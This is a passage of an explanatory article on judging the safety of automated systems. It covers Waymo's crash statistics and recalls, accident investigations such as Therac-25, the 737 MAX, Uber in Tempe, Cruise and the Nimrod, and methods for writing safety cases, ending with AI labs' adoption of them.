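Empty cars are a more serious problem for the comparison. In California, Waymo's cars drive about half their miles with nobody inside, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty Waymos, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes involving occupied ones. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in the crash and that its airbag figures show the same 82% reduction. The airbag figures are a good answer because airbags open whether or not anyone is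 in the car.

Miles driven without passengers also lower the number of crashes per mile. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, dividing its injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger doubles its published rate, leaving it 64% below the human benchmark. That figure is more relevant to someone who takes a robotaxi instead of driving, though human taxi drivers cover empty miles too.

Henry Liu, whose group ran the Autoware tests, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark and weighting it by location partly answer this objection, but don't help predict how the cars will do on freeways or in snow, which the data barely cover. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. In Atlanta, its early results show 87% fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles,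 which suggests that its performance can carry over to a new city with similar conditions.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that separating the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that studies of emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. The company relies on separate tests to approve each release.

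Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives about 28 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the roughly 162 that human drivers would have had. So there is no sign that the cars became more dangerous that spring. Three months of data would probably reveal an update that doubled the injury rate, but might not reveal one that caused a fatal error every 100 million miles.

Liu also told Zipper that he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis, because the companies control the data. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly provides one. Waymo points out that anyone can download its crash and location data. But no national rule requires a company to publish its mileage, so Waymo could stop publishing its own. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with separate totals for driving with and without a human supervisor.

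### Why Waymo's record doesn't cover other companies

A crash record is evidence about the cars that produced it. Another company's cars have different software and sensors, drive on different streets, and may rely on different remote staff. A low crash rate for Waymo shows that a driverless taxi can achieve such a rate, much as the 1995 drive showed that a computer could steer a car across a continent, but it doesn't show that a competitor's taxis have achieved it.

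Even a complete list of crashes is of little use for judging a fleet's safety without its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed. They couldn't tell whether 41 was a lot because Cruise had not published how many miles those cars had driven.

Tesla reveals even less. AGI Friday, written by a self-described Waymo "superfan", found nine reported crashes in the first six months of Tesla's robotaxi service, from June to December 2025. Four happened at 2 miles per hour or less. Tesla had blacked out the descriptions, so outsiders can't tell what happened. A crowdsourced estimate puts its robotaxi mileage in Austin at about 456,000 miles, which would mean one crash every 51,000 miles. But an unknown share of those miles had a safety driver at the wheel, and excluding them would make the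 rate worse. Comparing this rate with police-reported human crashes would be unfair, because people don't call the police about a bump at walking pace.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the other American fleets as too small and secretive to judge. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and May Mobility reported two. These counts include crashes with a safety driver aboard. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

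The Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, which would be enough to measure its rate of injury crashes quite precisely. But people outside the company can learn almost nothing about safety from those miles, because the Chinese government publishes no crash data and, according to the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover, censors remove the public's posts about robotaxi crashes.

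### Why disengagement counts were a poor substitute

Before companies had driverless miles to report, people often ranked them by their test cars' disengagements. California required companies to report these every year, so they were one of the few figures anyone could compare.

Comparing companies by how often their test drivers took over was misleading because the companies tested on different roads. Suppose one company's drivers take over once every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban streets, and another's once every 1,000 miles in a crowded city centre. The first company looks ten times better, but its car might do worse than the second company's in the city. A single count also gives the same weight to taking over to avoid a child in the road as to taking over because the car is waiting too long to turn.

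Publishing the ranking could also make testing less safe. A company can improve its figure by choosing easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, and waiting longer makes a crash more likely. The public most needs a measure once a company removes the driver, but this one cannot be calculated then because nobody is there to intervene.

Engineers can still learn from individual takeovers. Liu says about 95% of takeovers and crashes happen in situations that are routine for a human driver.

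### Dangerous defects behind a good average

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The company's average injury rate was already far below that of human drivers. The average can stay low despite such a fault because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of driving.

Suppose, using invented rates, that human drivers injure a child at a stopped school bus once every 500 million miles and a faulty fleet does so ten times as often. Over 271.3 million miles, the fault would add about five injury crashes to Waymo's 183, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%.

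Some dangerous behaviour isn't counted in the average crash rate. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have been partly to blame, it had usually stopped in a bad place.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after more than two minutes, an SUV swerved to pass it and hit a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

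Nothing touched the Waymo, so the company's rules exclude the crash from its comparison. The rule is reasonable because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't hit. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, this method will miss some of the crashes they cause.

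## What accident investigations and recalls reveal

Investigators can often use logs, wreckage and company records to find out why a particular crash happened, which a crash rate doesn't explain. In the cases below, people had some evidence of safety beforehand, but it depended on an assumption that turned out to be false.

### Therac-25: an analysis without software faults

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the accidents in 1993.

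The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, which had to be in place before the beam came on. Earlier models had hardware that blocked the strong beam if the target was missing. AECL left most of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

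AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The analysis covered computer hardware failures but excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons within eight seconds. The software did not register the change because it was still setting the magnets. The hospital had already treated more than 500 patients with the machine, but the fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, and operators got faster with practice. The failure rate could therefore rise as staff gained experience, so the record of past treatments could not reliably predict the safety of future ones.

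AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the overdose and told the hospital that the machine could not have caused one. After a second patient received an overdose in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator practised the typing until they could produce the error at will.

After an earlier accident with its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. The overdoses in Tyler, Texas, happened after that fix. Another overdose, in January 1987, had yet another cause, a counter that rolled over to zero on every 256th pass and made the software skip a check. The final remedy included hardware that could shut off the beam without the software.

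### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who would respond in four seconds

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the other in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing a combined 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor showed it pointing too high.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within one second and begin to correct it within three more, so they classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

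The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the movement MCAS caused, but had not simulated the sensor failure that triggered it. On the accident flights, the bad sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and MCAS activated again after the pilots countered it. A congressional committee later reported that, in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

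An independent regulator might have challenged the assumption, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international review found that the FAA was too little involved in MCAS to judge the effects.

The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. After the crash, the FAA told pilots which procedure to follow and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, but this still depended on pilots responding correctly amid the alarms. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The redesigned MCAS compares readings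 from both sensors and activates only once for each event.

### Uber in Tempe: an operator who would be watching

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the software's inferences.

| Seconds before impact | What the software inferred or did |
|---|---|
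| 5.6 | Radar detected a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detected an unknown object, apparently not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The object changed back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It was a bicycle, apparently not moving |
| 2.5 | It was a bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It was an unknown object partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around it |
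| 1.2 | It was a bicycle fully in the car's lane, too late to steer around |
| 0.2 | The car sounded a warning and began to slow |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not recognize that she was steadily crossing the road.

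Uber's developers had deliberately added the one-second delay before the car began to slow because it often braked for false alarms, and they relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies. With the braking figures used earlier for the simple monitor, a car that braked 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 28 miles per hour instead of 39.

Before the crash, the operator of Uber's test car was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Uber's test miles were evidence about a car with a person watching it, but a person who almost never has to intervene tends to stop watching. Uber could have checked whether its operators were paying attention by reviewing video of them, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely did.

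### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback that caused injury

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car was designed to clear the road after a minor side collision, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise a person under the car.

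Earlier that year, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers. That comparison could hardly have shown what a car would do with a person trapped beneath it. The designers had treated pulling over as the safe response when something went wrong, but in this case pulling over caused serious injuries.

Cruise's staff learned about the dragging within hours. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff then met regulators and planned to show them the video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change what they do after a collision. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false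 report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Regulators and the public had relied on Cruise to describe its own crashes. An omission like this one also makes a published crash record less trustworthy, because outsiders can't tell what else the company may have left out.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls involve much less harmful events, but federal filings document them in detail. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September. Waymo's cars were already programmed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the stop arm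 was still out.

Millions of safe miles with older software couldn't have revealed the fault that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses illegally, because the older software didn't behave that way. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Even if that figure is right, it counts only collisions, and none of the cars that passed a bus because of this fault hit anyone.

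Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. That month, WXIA-TV in Atlanta also aired a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had videos of 20 illegal passes since the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*). The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children were arriving or leaving. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it would.

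Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17, before it filed the recall, but the cars kept passing school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

A car can pass a school bus for more than one reason. In the January 2026 case involving a remote assistant, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and waited while four others went past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It moved only after the assistant wrongly answered that there was no bus with active signals. Changing how the car decides whether it is blocking a bus would not prevent an assistant's mistake.

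The Austin district also tried to help train the cars to stop, but the attempt failed, according to a March 2026 *Wired* article that Koopman cites to support his doubts about retraining. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it.

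### Closed freeways and a hidden police officer

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). They still could not handle every kind of closure. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it gave its cars better information about closures. On May 18, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

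Waymo's engineers found two causes. Sometimes the car didn't recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The update was meant to reduce both problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. In early November, three drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

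On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars had entered construction zones again despite the corrective actions that followed the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well. To resume them in California, it must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

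Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car apparently didn't treat the instruction as still in force once it couldn't see the officer. A car waiting for a road worker holding a stop sign would likewise need to keep obeying the sign if a truck drove between them.

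| Recall | Vehicles | Events reported | Stated remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations from September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Software update, finished November 17, 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 6 cars in April and 7 on May 18 | Software update, finished June 29, and better information about planned closures |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 8 incidents from October 1 to November 6, and 3 on November 9 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix |
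| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision | Software update, finished November 6 |

### Assumptions that more driving would not have tested

Driving more miles does expose some faults. Within weeks of the new release, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car passing a school bus, and more freeway driving presumably would have revealed the trouble with closed ramps sooner. But extra miles test an assumption only if they include the relevant conditions. Uber could have driven another million miles with attentive operators without learning what would happen with a distracted one. Cruise could have driven many times as far without trapping anyone under a car, and no amount of driving would have tested whether its staff would tell regulators everything.

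Some of these assumptions would have been easy to check in other ways. Boeing could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with all the alarms sounding. AECL could have asked someone outside the company to review the Therac-25's software. But someone has to notice an assumption before they can check it, and engineers analysing a machine find it harder to notice assumptions about people or organisations.

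Fixes need as much scrutiny as original designs. The Therac-25, the 737 MAX and Waymo's cars all failed again after a fix, in several cases because it addressed only one cause of the same dangerous outcome. A developer who corrects the cause of one incident has evidence only about that cause. To claim that its cars will no longer pass stopped school buses, Waymo has to consider its remote assistants as well as the software, and then check how the updated cars behave in service.

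### What case reports leave out

Investigators study accidents, so they see false assumptions much more often than true ones. Boeing's assumption about pilots followed FAA guidance, and manufacturers had relied on similar assumptions for other airliners that flew safely for decades. Crashes can show that an assumption was false for a particular aircraft, but not how often such assumptions fail.

Incident counts also need to be converted to rates before they can be compared. Six vehicles passed the Austin school bus in January, and only one was a Waymo. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no comparison. Without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, nobody can tell from the 20 videos whether the cars pass them more often than human drivers do. Counts also depend on monitoring. The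 bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, and a district with such cameras may report many more incidents than one without them.

Hindsight can also make a failure look easier to prevent than it was. Readers of the Uber timeline know that the object was a woman crossing the road, so 5.6 seconds looks like ample warning. Before the crash, the developers had a car that often braked for nothing, which can also cause collisions, and they added the one-second delay to address this. It is fairer to judge people by whether they had evidence at the time that their assumption was false. Boeing had such evidence six years before the first crash, when its test pilot took ten seconds to respond.

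## Combining the evidence in a safety case

AECL, Boeing and Uber all had some evidence that their machines were safe, but it supported less than they thought. A *safety case* is a document in which developers explain why they believe a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and give the evidence for each reason. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and a UN regulation now requires them for automated cars.

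Developers need such a document because each kind of evidence depends on the others. In an article for the University of York, Simon Burton proposes a different use for each method. He would simulate rare cases, use mathematical proof to verify limited properties of parts such as the software that plans the car's path, and use road tests to find common faults and those that appear only when all the parts work together. He also suggests estimating the failure rate from near misses, which are frequent enough to count. That estimate relies on assumptions about how near misses relate to crashes, and developers have to support those assumptions with other tests or facts about the design.

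### A closed road, worked through

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument is the reason for thinking that some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, makes a larger claim true.

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show that, in the area it serves, a car with its current software enters a closed road or lane no more than once in 10 million miles. It divides this top claim into four subclaims. All the figures here are invented.

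| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The map lists 9 in 10 closures, and cars avoid every closure it lists | A month of video from the fleet, which staff compared with the map |
| The car's sensors and software recognise at least 999 in 1,000 closures | Tests on 3,000 closures, on a track and in simulation, without a miss |
| A car that has recognised a closure stays out of it unless the alternative is a collision | A proof about the path-planning software, and simulations in which another hazard appears beside the closure |
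| If cars begin to enter closures more often, the company notices and stops them within a day | Fleet records and a practice drill |

The safety case combines the evidence by multiplying rates. If a car meets a road closure every 1,000 miles and one in ten closures is missing from the map, it meets an unmapped closure every 10,000 miles. If it fails to recognise one in 1,000 of those, it enters a closed road once every 10 million miles.

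A reviewer objects that the 3,000 test closures were all planned roadworks, with cones and signs. Planned roadworks are also the closures most likely to be on the map. The unlisted ones will mostly be unplanned, such as a police officer holding back traffic after a crash, and these may be the hardest to recognise. Suppose the car recognises all planned roadworks but misses one in 100 of the unlisted closures. It still recognises 999 in 1,000 closures overall, so all four subclaims are true. But it enters a closed road once every million miles, ten times as often as the top claim allows. A fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives about 4 million miles a week, would do so about four times a week.

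The company could answer the objection by testing its cars on 3,000 unlisted closures. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 71 weeks to encounter that many. The company could also weaken the top claim, or keep the cars off roads where an unexpected closure is most dangerous. Until it does one of these, it should record the objection as unanswered in the safety case.

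### Notations and standards

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In *goal structuring notation*, which researchers at York developed in the 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the argument that breaks it into subclaims, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is incomplete. The diagrams help because written safety cases can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

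A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made. The closed-road case would look complete in this notation, because every subclaim has a circle beneath it.

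UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, deals with the content of a safety case, which it defines as a structured argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application and environment. It gives developers long lists of things to consider, and they must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test, but it does require an independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal whether a claim has become false. For the closed-road case, developers could measure how often cars enter closures that were not on the map. The lists can remind a team of dangers that others have already met, but a team could work through all of them and still overlook a new danger.

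The recognition subclaim depends on a neural network, and York researchers developed a method called AMLAS for networks like this. The car's developers first work out what the car needs from the network and turn this into requirements, for example that the network must detect a row of cones at 60 metres in rain. They then justify their training data, their training method, their tests on data the network has not seen, and finally the way they install it in the car. At each stage they add a piece to the safety case. If they had to justify the data in this way, somebody would have a good chance of noticing that all the pictures show planned roadworks. Chen and colleagues say the method is laborious, because people do most of it by hand, and doesn't fully deal with systems that keep learning in service.

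### Looking for reasons to doubt

The reviewer's objection in the closed-road example is a *defeater*, a reason why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. A video of the car driving past cones into a closed lane would be evidence against the recognition subclaim itself. The objection about planned roadworks only removes a reason to believe the subclaim, without showing that the car fails at anything.

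Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to the method they proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers write counterclaims, and sometimes whole counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe, and then try to refute them. The finished case records the defeaters and the answers to them, and someone has to openly accept any unrefuted defeater as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be too. The closed-road case doesn't meet this standard, as the reviewer showed. The company could repair the logic by claiming that the car recognises 999 in 1,000 *unlisted* closures, but it would then be obvious that the 3,000 tests don't support the claim.

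Developers still have to think of the defeaters. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, suggest that at each stage of development they go through six categories borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Considering "people" might have led Uber to ask what would happen if the operator stopped watching.

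*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that records how many defeaters the developers have identified and how many they have resolved. A high score doesn't establish that enough defeaters have been resolved, because it doesn't account for how serious the remaining ones are or how many the developers missed. If the robotaxi company had found ten and resolved nine, its score would be 9 out of 10, but the remaining one may mean that cars enter closed roads ten times too often. A team that searched less thoroughly, and found and resolved only the nine easy ones, would score 9 out of 9.

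Multiplying the assessors' confidence in each subclaim doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a case needs ten subclaims to be true and assessors are 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 60%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on whether the subclaims tend to fail together. In 2017 the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that the methods can give implausible answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI models and treats the resulting numbers as useful for comparing cases, even if they can't provide an absolute probability that a model is safe.

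### What Waymo has published

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the car industry. The case covers the whole taxi service, including remote assistance, and sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's hardware and design, its driving behaviour or how the company operates it. For each of Waymo's test methods, the case has to show that the evidence is credible, the argument built on it is sound, and staff apply the method as described.

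Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) listed the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready. One compares predicted crash rates with those of human drivers. Another covers cars that stop in bad places, and a third, for severe crashes, considers how quickly testers are still discovering new dangerous scenarios. Several would apply to closed roads. For example, under the criterion on traffic rules, Waymo turns each rule into requirements it can test, and for the most important ones sets a target such as a success rate per encounter.

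An expert responsible for each method reports on the new version, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve it. No formula combines the twelve results, because Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet add up such different risks into one number. The board can also approve a version with limits on where it drives, in what weather and for how many miles. This is sensible under uncertainty, since a fleet that drives fewer miles has fewer chances to cause harm before monitoring reveals a fault. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the crash record after release as a check on the predictions made before it.

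Waymo has not published the safety case itself. Favarò and colleagues describe the 2023 document as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the 2025 paper omits the numerical targets, although other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum scores. That is a good reason not to propose targets for everyone, but Waymo could still publish its own. Outsiders can judge whether the method is reasonable, but they can't check a particular release against it. For example, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether the safety case lacked a claim about such closures, rested on poor evidence, or accepted the risk.

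An auditor can see more than the public. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. TÜV SÜD spent several months comparing the programme and Waymo's remote assistance with industry standards and best practice, according to the announcement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025). The audit is evidence that Waymo follows a serious process, but much weaker evidence that any particular claim about the cars is true, because a company can follow a good process and still overlook a defeater.

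### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct in a compartment beside the fuselage. In the years before the accident, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

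Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The duct had been in the aircraft for decades, and Nimrods were known to leak fuel. But the people doing the work generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

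The assessors used the 30-year record to support the wrong claim. It was evidence of how often Nimrods crash, but the analysis was meant to determine whether fuel could meet a hot duct, and the record couldn't rule that out. The developers of a robotaxi with an excellent crash record could easily make the same mistake.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues that safety cases encourage this failure. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. She would rather have engineers start from the ways the system could cause harm and try to show that it is unsafe. Her objection is strong because it applies even to honest and competent teams, who can still produce a case with 3,000 tests on planned roadworks and none on the closures that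 matter.

One common response is to give the work to different people. Waymo's safety case team is separate from the people who run the test methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. Formal independence is not enough, though, as QinetiQ's role shows. Yu and colleagues write that reviewers often know much less about the system than its developers do and have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, so they may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning.

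Assurance 2.0 answers more of Leveson's objection because it makes the search for failures part of the method. But a team convinced its product is safe can also write weak defeaters and refute them. Searching for defeaters will probably work best if the searchers gain something by succeeding, as an outside laboratory or a rival might.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would not start by assuming the system was safe. Even the Nimrod case had one advantage over having none, because BAE had written down its reasoning and he could show exactly where it was wrong, although only after 14 people had died.

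### Whether safety cases work

Hardly any research can show whether writing a safety case makes a system safer. The ideal study would give comparable teams the same system, have only half of them write a safety case, and count the accidents afterwards. No one has done this for a real aircraft or car, and it would take an enormous number of operating hours, for the same reasons that road testing is so slow. Researchers have mostly interviewed practitioners and examined existing cases instead. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues found enough faulty reasoning in real safety arguments to classify the errors by type. Their work shows that faulty arguments are accepted, but it doesn't measure how many accidents sound arguments prevent.

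The newer methods have even less of a track record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a case. Assurance 2.0's recommendations are a sensible response to what went wrong with the Nimrod, but too few people seem to use the method for anyone to know whether it would have helped.

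Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into the body, and makers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the pumps had reached the market through the 510(k) route. In 2010 the FDA proposed that makers of new pumps submit a safety case with their application, and it issued the final guidance in 2014. The guidance is formally a recommendation, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the FDA in some other way. It lists kinds of hazard for makers to address, including software faults, mechanical faults and user errors.

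A pump maker might claim, for example, that its pump warns the user before interrupted flow causes harm, and support the claim with tests in which engineers block the tube. A good reviewer would ask what happens if the tube comes loose. Pumps usually detect a blockage from the rise in pressure, and a loose tube may not raise it, so the pump might give no warning. A maker that only compared its pump with an earlier model might never have to consider this problem, particularly if the earlier model had the same weakness.

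Recalls since 2014 don't show whether safety cases for infusion pumps worked. Recalls have continued, but hospitals keep pumps for many years, so older models without a safety case remained in use. A fall in recalls could also have come from the additional testing with real users that the same guidance asked for. To isolate the effect of safety cases, researchers would need to compare faults in pumps that had them with faults in similar pumps that didn't, accounting for how widely hospitals used each.

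### Systems without a bounded domain

Some developers of general AI models have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star", and the company wants structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, the training team has to respond, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. The dissenting report makes a version of the defeater search part of the approval process, though everyone involved still works for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, extends the approach with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before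 its release.

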